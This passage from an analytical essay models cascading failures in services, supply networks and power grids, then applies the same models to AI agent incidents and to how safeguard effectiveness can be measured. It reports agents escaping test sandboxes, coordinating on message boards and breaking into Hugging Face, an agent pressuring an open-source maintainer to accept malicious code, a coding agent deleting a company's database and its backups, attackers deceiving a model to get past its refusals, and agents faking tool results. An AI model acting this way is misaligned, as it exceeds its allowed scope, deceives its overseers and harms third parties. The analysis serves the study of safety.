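In the example, this is true whenever *D* is between 333 and 1,000. The next table shows what different measures achieve once the service is down, assuming that turning a client away takes no capacity and that the client does not come back.

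| Measure | Attempts per second | Capacity | Does the service recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 1,000 | No |
| Turn away 20% of clients | 1,920 | 1,000 | No |
| Add 20% more capacity | 2,400 | 1,200 | No |
| Allow one retry instead of two | 1,600 | 1,000 | No |
| Turn away 60% of clients | 960 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Limit retries to 20% of new requests | 960 | 1,000 | Yes |

Turning clients away has no lasting effect unless the operator turns away at least about 58% of them. The service then recovers, and the operator can readmit everyone because 800 requests a second is within the service's normal capacity.

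Turning away 20% of requests from the start could still have prevented the outage. If the burst had reached 1,040 requests a second, cutting it by a fifth would have left 832, which would not have overloaded the service. A weak intervention can therefore prevent a collapse that it could not reverse.

### How common metastable failures are

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade were metastable. Retries kept more than half of the failures going, and in over 55% of cases engineers reduced the load directly, for example by dropping requests. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours. Companies mainly publish reports on severe incidents, so these figures may not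 describe smaller failures.

Huang and colleagues also explain that operators accept the risk because a cache, which stores recent answers, lets a database support more traffic than it could handle alone. If the cache handles 90% of requests, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support a service that receives 3,000. But if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. Cutting traffic by 20% would still leave it with eight times the load it can handle.

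In experiments, whether a service collapsed depended on how large the trigger was, how long it lasted and how close the service already was to its limit. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulation to predict when a service is vulnerable. An operator could use such a prediction to work out how much load to shed, which an ordinary test below the limit would not reveal.

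### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS rents computing power and storage to other companies. At 11:48 PM Pacific time on 19 October 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the automation that updates the database's Internet address records.

For reliability, three copies of a program independently update the addresses of an AWS database. One copy was running unusually late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set during a routine clean-up, which left the database with no address. The redundancy protected AWS against losing one copy, but it also let two working copies interfere with each other.

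Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 AM, but customers still could not start new servers. The system that manages AWS's physical servers must regularly renew a lease on each one, and many leases had expired while the database was down. There were so many to renew that the attempts timed out. The system then queued more attempts and made no progress, a state AWS calls congestive collapse. At 4:14 AM, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the machines that ran the system, which cleared their queues. The system had renewed all the leases by 5:28 AM.

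A backlog of network updates then caused a further failure. Newly started servers did not yet have working network connections, so automatic health checks failed even when the equipment was healthy. Automation then removed healthy equipment from service, leaving some applications with too little capacity for their load. Connection errors stopped only after engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 AM.

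The original fault lasted a little over two and a half hours, but the whole event lasted fourteen and a half hours. AWS attributes the outage to a timing flaw in conventional automation and does not mention AI.

AWS said it would fix the timing flaw. It also planned changes that would limit the damage from other triggers as well, including a cap on how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks and a throttle that admits less work as the queue grows. Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies during the outage, although the copies were slow to synchronise with Northern Virginia.

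### When every product needs several suppliers

The AWS failure reached many services because they depended on the database directly or through another service. Elliott, Golub and Leduc show in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020) that such dependencies can cause a sudden collapse without any overload. In their model, every product needs several inputs, and a firm has several possible suppliers for each input. A firm can produce only if, for every input, it has a working link to at least one supplier that can itself produce.

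Take the case of two inputs with two suppliers each. Let *x* be the chance that a link works and *r* the share of suppliers that can produce. A given supplier delivers with probability *xr*, and both suppliers of an input fail to deliver with probability (1 − *xr*)². The firm therefore obtains that input with probability 1 − (1 − *xr*)², and it needs both inputs. In a very long supply chain, firms and their suppliers are in the same position, so *r* must be the same for both:

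*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)²)².

At an *x* of 0.84, the only solution is zero, and output collapses. At 0.85, about 86% of firms can produce. The jump occurs at 27/32, or about 0.844, where output goes from zero to 79%. Raising *x* from 0.90 to 0.91 increases the share of firms that can produce by only about one percentage point, from 96.6% to 97.5%.

The jump occurs because two suppliers per input can make up for a few failures but not for many. Let *x* be 0.85. If 95% of suppliers can produce, 93% of their customers can too, and the losses soon level off along the chain. If only 10% of suppliers can produce, a firm has a 16% chance of obtaining each input and less than a 3% chance of obtaining both, so output shrinks rapidly at every stage. When *x* is below the threshold, the losses never level off, even if every firm at the start of the chain can produce.

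If each product needs one input instead of two, the solution for *x* above 0.5 is *r* = (2*x* − 1)/*x*², which rises smoothly from zero. The jump therefore occurs only when products need more than one input. Requiring a third input raises the threshold from 0.84 to 0.90, while keeping two inputs and adding a third supplier for each lowers it to 0.65.

The standard weak intervention cuts the chance that each link fails by 20%.

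| Chance that a link fails | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| 25% → 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 16% → 12.8% | 0% | 93% |
| 15% → 12% | 86% | 94% |
| 10% → 8% | 97% | 98% |

The cut restores production only if the initial failure rate is between about 15.6% and 19.5%, a narrow range like the one just above a reproduction number of 1.

### Shorter supply chains

The sudden jump also happens only if the supply chain is long. Elliott and colleagues start from firms that need no specialised suppliers and can always produce, then apply the right-hand side of the equation once for each further stage. The next table gives the results for the two values of *x* on either side of the threshold.

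| Number of stages | Output at *x* = 0.84 | Output at *x* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 87% |
| 20 | 79% | 87% |
| 50 | 24% | 86% |
| No limit | 0% | 86% |

Computer services probably have far fewer than 50 such stages. With five stages, cutting each link's chance of failure from 16% to 12.8% raises output from 87% to 93%. This roughly halves the losses, which is a larger effect than the 20% reduction in link failures but much smaller than the change from collapse to near-full production.

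Elliott and colleagues also study what happens when each firm chooses how much to spend on reliable links. Under a range of conditions, firms that consider only their own profits spend just enough to leave the network at the threshold, where a small drop in the reliability of every link causes a collapse. A planner acting for everyone would never choose that point. The problem is similar to that of the companies that waited for others to install message checks, because a firm's reliability also benefits its customers.

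The model treats link failures as independent, so it leaves out common-cause failures, such as an outage at a cloud service that two AI model providers both use.

### When preventing small failures makes large ones more frequent

A safeguard can also make the worst outcome more likely. Newman, Carreras and colleagues, in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, simulated a power grid in which growing demand pushes the grid towards its limits and engineers upgrade it in response to blackouts. They found that efforts to prevent small blackouts could sometimes make large ones more frequent. This may be because engineers strengthen the grid less often when there are fewer small blackouts, even as demand grows.

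Suppose a region has 50 small blackouts a year that cost $1 million each and one large blackout that costs $100 million. A measure that prevents a fifth of the small ones saves $10 million a year. If it also makes large blackouts 10% more frequent, their expected cost rises by $10 million a year, which cancels the savings. An operator who counted blackouts without considering their cost would still report a reduction of nearly 20%.

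This effect is not inevitable. Newman and colleagues say that mitigation can also make blackouts of all sizes rarer without changing the ratio of large to small ones. The mechanism also depends on the grid moving back towards its limits. If an operator kept the extra safety margin instead of using it to carry more power, preventing small blackouts would not necessarily cause larger ones.

The evidence from real grids is mixed. *For the Grid and Through the Grid* (2010) cites an analysis by Hines and colleagues that found large US blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite efforts to prevent them. This is compatible with the theory, but growing demand or ageing equipment could also explain it. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* examined 19 years of North American data and questioned whether grids drive themselves towards a critical point.

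Simulation results also differ, with some simulations producing blackouts of every size and others almost only very small and very large ones. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020) found in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* that either pattern can appear, depending on how much overload the lines tolerate and how overloaded lines fail. The claim that small measures backfire therefore has to be tested on the particular system.

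### Links that protect one network and endanger two

Connecting two networks can help one absorb the other's excess load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) studied this in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, using a sandpile model in which units of load land on random nodes. A node topples when its load reaches its limit and passes one unit to each neighbour. On average, each toppling causes one more, so the reproduction number is 1, and most cascades are small but a few are enormous.

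In a simulation of two networks of 2,000 nodes, each node had three links within its own network, and some nodes were also linked to the other network. As the share of nodes with these extra links rose from 0.1% to 7.5%, the chance that a cascade toppled more than half of one network fell by 70%. Above 7.5%, the chance rose again, because the extra links also let in cascades from the other network.

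Even at the best value of *p*, the added links made small cascades more common and the largest cascades across both networks larger. In the model, a node's capacity equals its number of links, and load builds up to match, so each added link makes more load available to a cascade. When Brummitt and colleagues replaced internal links with external ones instead of adding links, the largest system-wide cascades did not grow significantly. The growth in the largest cascades therefore came mainly from the extra load that built up to match the new capacity.

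The number of links that best protects one network may also differ from the number that best protects the other. When one had three internal links per node and the other had four, the largest cascades in the smaller-capacity network were rarest at a *p* of about 5%, compared with 30% for the other. The sandpile model leaves out the physics of electric current, so these percentages are not a guide for real grids. The general result, that linking two networks can protect each one and still enlarge the worst joint failure, is more useful.

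### Agents that retry, switch and repair

Several layers of an AI system may retry the same failed request. If a connection program makes three attempts each time it is used, the agent using it runs it three times, and a supervising agent assigns the task three times, one task can generate 27 requests. Cutting the average number of attempts in every layer by 20% nearly halves that, to about 14. But a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 800 new ones can recover only if each new request leads to fewer than 1.25 attempts on average. A single limit across all layers would be more reliable than a small cut in each.

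Switching to a backup provider can also spread an outage. Suppose one model provider receives 600 requests a second, and another receives 400 and can handle 520. If the first goes down and all its customers switch, the second receives 1,000 and may fail too. If 20% of the displaced requests waited, the second would still receive 880. It has room for only 120 of the 600, so the other 80% have to wait or be refused in a way that uses too little capacity to cause an overload.

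Public information does not show how often this happens to AI services. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news*, a blog post on several outages in November 2026, found no details about what failed at Anthropic on 13 November. On the same day, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds saturated a network at the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Investigators suspected that a new router had triggered the problem. The post does not link the FAA problem to AI.

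Companies may also put agents in charge of repairs. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) predicts that such agents will resolve many routine problems but eventually meet one they cannot handle and make it worse. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents were still making more. If this forecast is right, repair agents would reduce the number of small outages but make some large ones harder to end.

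AWS's health checks show how this can happen without AI, and the planned limit on removing capacity could also apply to repair agents. Suppose a service has 100 healthy servers and needs 70, but an agent misclassifies 50 as broken and shuts them down. If the agent made 20% fewer mistakes, it would shut down 40, and the remaining 60 would still be overloaded. If it needed human approval to shut down more than 20 servers, at least 80 would keep running, however many it misclassified. This rule would slow the response when 50 servers really were broken, so a person would have to be available to approve shutting down the other 30.

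## What incidents with deployed AI agents show

Nobody can rerun a real incident with a slightly better safeguard, so the effect of a 20% cut in risk can only be inferred from the published facts. Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough published detail to attempt an estimate. In two of them, agents went beyond the limits of cybersecurity tests. In the other three, a coding agent deleted a company's data, a spy group used an AI model to attack about 30 organisations, and thieves used an AI chatbot's access to take data from hundreds of companies.

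### Tests that the agents could not pass

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an agent must turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability.

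All the sandboxes could install software from one shared store. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used the store to leave each other notes and then exploited previously unknown flaws in it to reach the internet. From there they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

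The cascade started with agents that could not solve their tasks. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any OpenAI model. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and in its first message it asked others for an idea.

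It was common for agents to start such boards. Agents had built a similar board during training in May. On 8 July they started another, and about five hours later an agent that did not know about it started the main one. OpenAI was running at least tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, and one in 1,000 of those with an unsolved task would start a board. They would start 4.4 boards on average, with a 98.8% chance of at least one. Making each agent 20% less likely to start a board would lower that chance to 97.0%.

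Removing the unsolved tasks would probably have achieved far more. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. But some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, and evaluators need hard tasks to find the limit of a model's ability.

OpenAI had cleared an earlier board just before the attack. After heavy use by agents crashed the store on 4 July, engineers switched to a fresh copy, which erased all the messages. They also blocked the flaws that agents had used. The first new runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents were exchanging messages again by 17:00 the next day. The clean-up had left the unsolved tasks and the shared store in place.

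The agents may also have become more likely to cause seeds over time. In one training run behind the main model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, partly because doing so had earned them rewards. A 25% rise in the chance of a seed would cancel out a weak intervention.

### How the attack gained members

The board had 53 agents posting after three hours and 76 after six, and many more joined when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. This growth seems to have come more from new agents finding a place where others already were than from agents passing a failure to each other, which is unusual for a cascade. Messages also stayed on the board for every later agent to read, so the number of contacts per failing agent had no fixed limit, and the data don't give a usable value for the reproduction number R.

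Wu and colleagues argue that the record is not enough to establish how the agents converged on one board. They might have learned its location through a hidden channel, had the same inputs, or discovered it separately. Separate discovery seems more likely for at least some agents, whose transcripts show them coming across the notes while looking through the store for a way to cheat.

On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. Many recognised that taking part was outside their task but reasoned that it would help their peers. One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to an excerpt in an online discussion of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

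Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. If 90% of them joined, a safeguard that cut each agent's overall chance of joining by 20% would have reduced the number from about 480 to about 384. A safeguard that cut the chance by 20% at each reading of the board would have stopped fewer agents, because they could read the invitations repeatedly.

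Neither reduction would probably have stopped the intrusion, because it depended on a few discoveries that agents then shared. The agent that found the first way to read files had also found working passwords the day before. Another agent was the first to run commands on the servers. After that, hundreds of others could copy the method, so an attack with 384 participants might have gone almost as far as one with 480.

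Some agents coordinated the others. While it was active, one of these coordinators sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. It played only a small part in the attack on Hugging Face, where other coordinators took over. Removing this agent would have disrupted much of the earlier work but might not have prevented the intrusion.

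### A false belief about the scorer

Within hours of starting the main board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret code that proves a task is solved. They had read the benchmark's paper and assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the code, so they did not simply submit it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but much of the work on the board, including the attack, went into getting around it. Hundreds of agents were occupied by this error, which resembled one in the AI Village, where four agents searched for a contact list that did not exist.

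Investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly aimed to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI also describes the agents as looking for solutions. Hugging Face worked from about 17,600 recorded actions, whereas Wijk and colleagues also had the agents' reasoning, which is better evidence of motive.

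If Hugging Face's account is right, storing the solutions elsewhere would have removed the agents' motive for the break-in. If Wijk and colleagues are right, it would not have, but telling the agents how the scorer worked might have prevented the break-in, although they could then have cheated on the test without leaving the sandbox.

### Warnings, safeguards and the end of the attack

OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced it to the benchmark, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. The crash on 4 July led to repairs, and the tests restarted two days after engineers found that the store was compromised. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI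 missed some of the warning signs and failed to act on others.

Suppose staff had a 70% chance of failing to stop the problem at each of these three points. If the failures were independent, the chance of failing at all three would be 34%, and cutting each 70% chance by a fifth, to 56%, would lower it to 18%. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding did not know about the board or understand its significance as late as 6 July. If that one gap explains all three failures, the same cut lowers the chance of failing at all three only from 70% to 56%. Telling those leaders about the board might have helped more than improving any single alert.

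OpenAI already had a much stronger safeguard: the instructions and software it uses in its products. In later tests, it found that agents running with them could become more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. Matching that would take 21 successive 20% cuts. If the same reduction applied to starting a board, the 4.4 boards in the earlier example would fall to 0.044, or about a 4% chance of at least one. These experiments were preliminary and run by OpenAI itself, and Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover safeguards.

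Two separate events ended the attack on Hugging Face. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Nobody has explained why. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the rest. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorting security alerts helped detect the intrusion. At that point the company did not know whose agents they were.

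Because the coordinators and many ordinary agents disappeared together, the drop in activity does not show how much the attack depended on its hubs.

A slightly faster response to the attack on Hugging Face would have achieved little. Agents first ran commands on the company's servers at about 16:00 UTC on 11 July, and within 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of servers. Their last recorded action came about 46 hours after the first command. A response 20% faster would have ended the attack after about 37 hours, long after the agents gained that access. To prevent that access, Hugging Face would have had to respond over 70% faster. The attack ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day.

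OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, when an alert pointed to agents attacking its own systems. It discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

That same day, agents running a different model had found keys and code that earlier agents left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. No agent had to persuade another. A failure can therefore continue after every agent involved is gone, unless someone also removes the files they left.

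### A maintainer who rejected the code

From 25 to 28 July, less than two weeks after the attack ended, AISI ran agents based on seven models on two hacking challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* calls the conditions deliberately permissive, because the agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

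In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that fake online identities were created to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who approves changes. The maintainer rejected the code. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident in about an hour. AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), says that the attempts failed and that AISI knows of no harm.

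This attack had the structure of a misuse chain, though no person directed it. The agent had to go beyond its task, submit the code and get it approved, and other people then had to install it. A 20% cut at the first step would have lowered the share of runs with unsanctioned actions from 8.2% to 6.6%, or from ten runs to about eight, so at least one such run would still have been almost certain.

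The attack required the maintainer's approval, so making approval 20% less likely would have cut the attack's chance of success by 20%. A single rejection is little evidence of how reliable such reviews are, because a maintainer who accepts half of all malicious code would have rejected this code half the time. An agent could also approach many projects, and the same cut in each approval would then reduce its overall chance of success by much less, as would be true of any step that can be repeated.

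Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that 17 of the 19 actions came from runs of one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. Keeping that model off the open internet would have prevented those 17, although AISI did not have this count before the tests.

### Backups within the agent's reach

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder said the deletion took nine seconds, left no usable backup and kept systems offline for more than 30 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*.

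The incident apparently began with a mismatch in login details during a routine job, which the agent tried to fix without asking. Its explanation afterwards was that it had broken every principle it had been given. That is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. Others pointed out that user error could not be ruled out.

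A safeguard that made such a deletion 20% less likely would have had a one-in-five chance of preventing this one. If the deletion had still happened, it would have destroyed just as much, because the same action could reach both the data and the backups.

Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance per year of mistakenly deleting a company's data. If the backups are stored in the same place, the company has a 10% chance of losing everything, and a weak intervention lowers that to 8%. If the company instead keeps backups where the agent cannot reach them, and they fail 5% of the time for other reasons, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.5%, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

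### Attackers who used AI

The two incidents from 2025 began with people who meant to cause harm. That November, Anthropic reported that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

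The attackers got past the model's training to refuse harmful requests by misleading it about the purpose of the work. The model sometimes hindered them, for example by claiming to have found login details that did not work. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts and warned affected organisations. The company is the only source for these figures.

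If "a small number" means four, a 20% cut in the chance of success per target would have left about three successful attacks on average. The chance of at least one success would have dropped only from 98.6% to 96.6%, because the group had 30 targets to try. Cutting the chance of success by 20% at each of five required stages would have left 1.3 successful attacks on average, provided the attackers could not repeat a failed stage. They probably could until Anthropic banned their accounts, which makes detection more valuable than a slightly higher refusal rate.

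In August 2025, thieves stole the access keys of Drift, an AI chatbot that companies connect to their customer records. Google's security researchers said the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations. The chatbot's language model did not malfunction. The theft could affect many organisations because each customer had given Drift a key, and the thieves obtained many keys at once. They used the keys from 8 to 18 August. Drift's owner, Salesloft, and the database provider Salesforce revoked them on 20 August.

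If Salesloft had made the original theft 20% less likely, a successful theft would still have affected about 700 customers. If one customer in five had made its key useless to outsiders, about 560 would have been affected. The identity company Okta had this kind of protection. It said the thieves tried to use its key and failed because it accepted connections only from approved addresses.

### How much time defenders had

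The five incidents lasted for very different lengths of time, which limited the kinds of safeguard that could have helped.

| Incident | How it advanced | What ended it | Time until it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Agents shared discoveries on a board | Many agents stopped for unknown reasons, then Hugging Face locked out the rest | About 46 hours after the first command on its servers |
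| AISI tests | A chain that needed a maintainer's approval | The maintainer's rejection and AISI's monitoring | Up to three days |
| PocketOS deletion | One action reached data and backups | Nothing | Nine seconds |
| Espionage campaign | Repeated attempts on about 30 targets | Account bans | About ten days after detection |
| Drift theft | Stolen keys from one shared service | Revocation of the keys | 12 days |

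Nobody could have responded to the PocketOS deletion in time, so only a limit set beforehand would have helped. In the other four incidents, defenders had hours or days, and quicker detection could have reduced the damage.

The people who stopped an incident were often not the ones operating the agents. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents six days before OpenAI noticed a problem, and the maintainer who rejected the code did not work for AISI. A company that tests only its own safeguards therefore leaves out part of what keeps an agent's failures from causing harm, and it cannot count on outsiders to step in next time.

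Safeguards on AI models can also hinder these outsiders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers. A filter that stops one attacker in five might therefore also delay a defender, and counting only blocked attacks would leave out that delay.

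### The incidents that nobody reports

A harmful attempt that a safeguard stops early usually leaves little to report, so incident records overstate how often attempts succeed. Suppose agents or attackers make 1,000 harmful attempts. The first safeguard stops 90% of them, and a second stops 80% of the remaining 100, so 20 succeed. If companies report every success but only 1% of the stopped attempts, the public hears of about 30 incidents, and two-thirds of those succeeded, compared with 2% of all attempts.

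The trend in reported incidents can also be misleading. Suppose better safeguards then cut successes from 20 to 16, while companies start to report 2% of the stopped attempts. The public now hears of about 36 incidents, a fifth more than before, even though successes have fallen by a fifth.

Some evidence suggests that the number of unreported incidents is large. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) summarises an Axios article of 26 September 2026 that counted at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other AI companies. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies, though some may have. The total also depends on what each company records as an incident.

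If ten of 20,000 incidents caused serious harm, a safeguard that prevented a fifth of all incidents would prevent 4,000. On average, only two of those would be serious, and none would be if the safeguard worked only on minor failures. A company could therefore report a large improvement while the number of serious incidents stayed the same.

Some failures leave public traces that outsiders can count without the company's help. Wu and colleagues describe about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems. The agents exchanged answers and ways around restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents used a public wiki as a message board. But a count of posts does not show how many agents read them and ignored them, which we need to know to estimate how likely an agent is to adopt what it reads.

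The two best-documented incidents also come from tests with some safeguards switched off. They show what agents can do under those conditions, but they are a poor guide to how often agents in ordinary products would do the same. The tests were probably easier to study in detail because OpenAI and AISI kept full records of the agents' actions.

Even those records have gaps. OpenAI set the dates for Wijk and colleagues' investigation, agreed the questions with them, and could remove non-public information. The three researchers spent six days at the company and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them too long to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that it misled them. A tendency that led the model to join other agents could also lead it to describe them too favourably, which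 would be a common-cause failure. About 7% of the transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked, although the researchers found only small tests of this kind.

One commenter in the online discussion of the investigation called for neutral investigators with the kind of access that the US agency for transport accidents has. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has made the more modest request that companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. To show how well safeguards work, the logs would also have to include the attempts that were stopped, which the public hardly ever hears about and which make up 980 of the 1,000 attempts in the example.

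## Measuring whether a weak intervention worked

A company that logs every incident may still have too few to tell whether a weak intervention worked. Suppose it expects *m* incidents in the period before it installs a safeguard. If the safeguard prevents a share *d* of incidents, the company expects (1 − *d*)*m* in an equally long period afterwards. If incidents are independent, each count has a variance equal to its mean. The difference between the counts then has a mean of *dm* and a standard deviation of √((2 − *d*)*m*).

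By the usual standard, a test should report a change only 5% of the time when there is none, and should detect a real change of the chosen size 80% of the time (80% power). This requires an expected difference of 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard deviations. Solving for *m* gives

*m* = 2.8² × (2 − *d*) / *d*².

For a 20% fall, that is 7.84 × 1.8 / 0.04, or about 353 incidents before the safeguard and 282 after.

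| Fall to detect | Incidents before | Incidents after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,490 | 1,340 |
| 20% | 353 | 282 |
| 50% | 47 | 24 |

At ten wrong orders a month, the purchasing company would need nearly three years of data from before the safeguard, and as much from after, to reliably detect a 20% reduction. By then it would probably have changed its model too. If it compared the month before the safeguard with the month after, the second month would have at least as many wrong orders about 36% of the time, even though the safeguard worked. Public incident reports are even less suitable, because a change in reporting habits can easily shift the number of reports by more than 20%.

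### When one incident involves hundreds of agents

The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face copied each other's methods, so they count as one observation when estimating how often such attacks start. Suppose OpenAI had installed a safeguard afterwards and seen no such attack over a period as long as the one before the safeguard. The number of attacking agents would have fallen from about 700 to zero. That drop would be weak evidence that the safeguard worked, because a single attack in two equal periods has a 50% chance of falling in the first even if the safeguard does nothing.

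Cascades therefore increase the data a company needs. If a safeguard makes seeds 20% rarer and the company counts failures, it has to multiply the 353 by a factor equal to the average of the squared cascade size divided by the square of the average size. This factor is 1/(1 − R) when failures spread in the Poisson pattern.

| R | Average failures per cascade | Cascades needed before | Failures needed before |
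|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 710 | 1,400 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1,800 | 8,800 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7,100 | 141,000 |

Counting cascades instead of failures would require only 353 cascades, whatever the value of R. But the number of cascades would not change if the safeguard made them smaller instead of rarer.

The same factor applies to financial losses, which are often heavy-tailed: a few events account for most of the harm. Suppose 99 incidents in 100 cost $10,000 and the other costs $10 million. A sample of 100 incidents has a 37% chance of containing no large one, in which case the average loss is $10,000. With one large incident the average is about $110,000, and with two it is about $210,000. To detect a 20% drop in incidents from total losses, a company would need data on about 29,000 incidents from before the safeguard. Some heavy-tailed distributions have infinite variance,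 so the formula gives no finite number for them.

### Testing one step many times

Testers can run a single step repeatedly, with and without the safeguard, instead of waiting for incidents. If the safeguard lowers the chance of failure from 50% to 40%, they need about 380 trials of each kind to detect the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level. A fall from 80% to 64% takes about 120 of each. Rare failures still require many more trials, about 35,000 of each kind for a fall from 1% to 0.8%.

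The testers can then calculate the system-level outcome, for instance with the product rule for a misuse chain. If the model of the chain leaves something out, such as retries or a weakness that several steps share, the error can be much larger than 20%.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) were looking for a common way to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, they report two estimates of the chance that an attacker takes over a company's network. Multiplying the chances of passing eight phases, from reconnaissance to making money from the attack, gave 0.084. The other estimate was 0.60, because Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 runs on AISI's simulated network. The researchers describe these as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

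Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 6 successes in 10 and a rate of 8.4%. The 95% confidence interval for 6 in 10 runs from about 26% to 88%, and even the lower end is three times 8.4%.

The two methods probably measured different attacks. The phase estimates came from experts who considered ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, before Mythos Preview existed. Real companies may have active defenders, which the simulated network lacked. The simulation also gave the agent a fixed way in and ended once it had copied the data out. Leaving out the estimates for getting in (60%) and making money (80%) raises the product from 0.084 to 0.17.

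Moderate differences at each phase could account for the rest. Raising an attacker's chance of passing each of seven phases from 70% to 93% raises the chance of completing all seven from 8% to 60%. An agent that can retry a failed step within a run may well pass each phase that much more often than an expert would expect from a single try.

A 20% cut at one phase lowers the total probability of success to 0.067 under one estimate and 0.48 under the other, and its practical value depends on which estimate is right. Over ten attempts, an attacker's chance of at least one success falls from 58% to 50% under the first estimate but stays close to 100% under the second.

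The gap between the methods is as large as the effect of about nine successive 20% cuts. A company that used one method before installing a safeguard and the other afterwards could report a large change even if the safeguard had no effect. Even with a single method, the test conditions have to stay the same. Anterola and colleagues note that results on the simulated network improved by up to 59% when agents could use ten times as many tokens. They propose fixing the token budget and the number of runs in advance.

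### Planting errors and following them

A tracer is a harmless error that testers plant in a system and then follow, as Xie and colleagues did with their codeword. Testers can use a tracer without knowing every route through the system.

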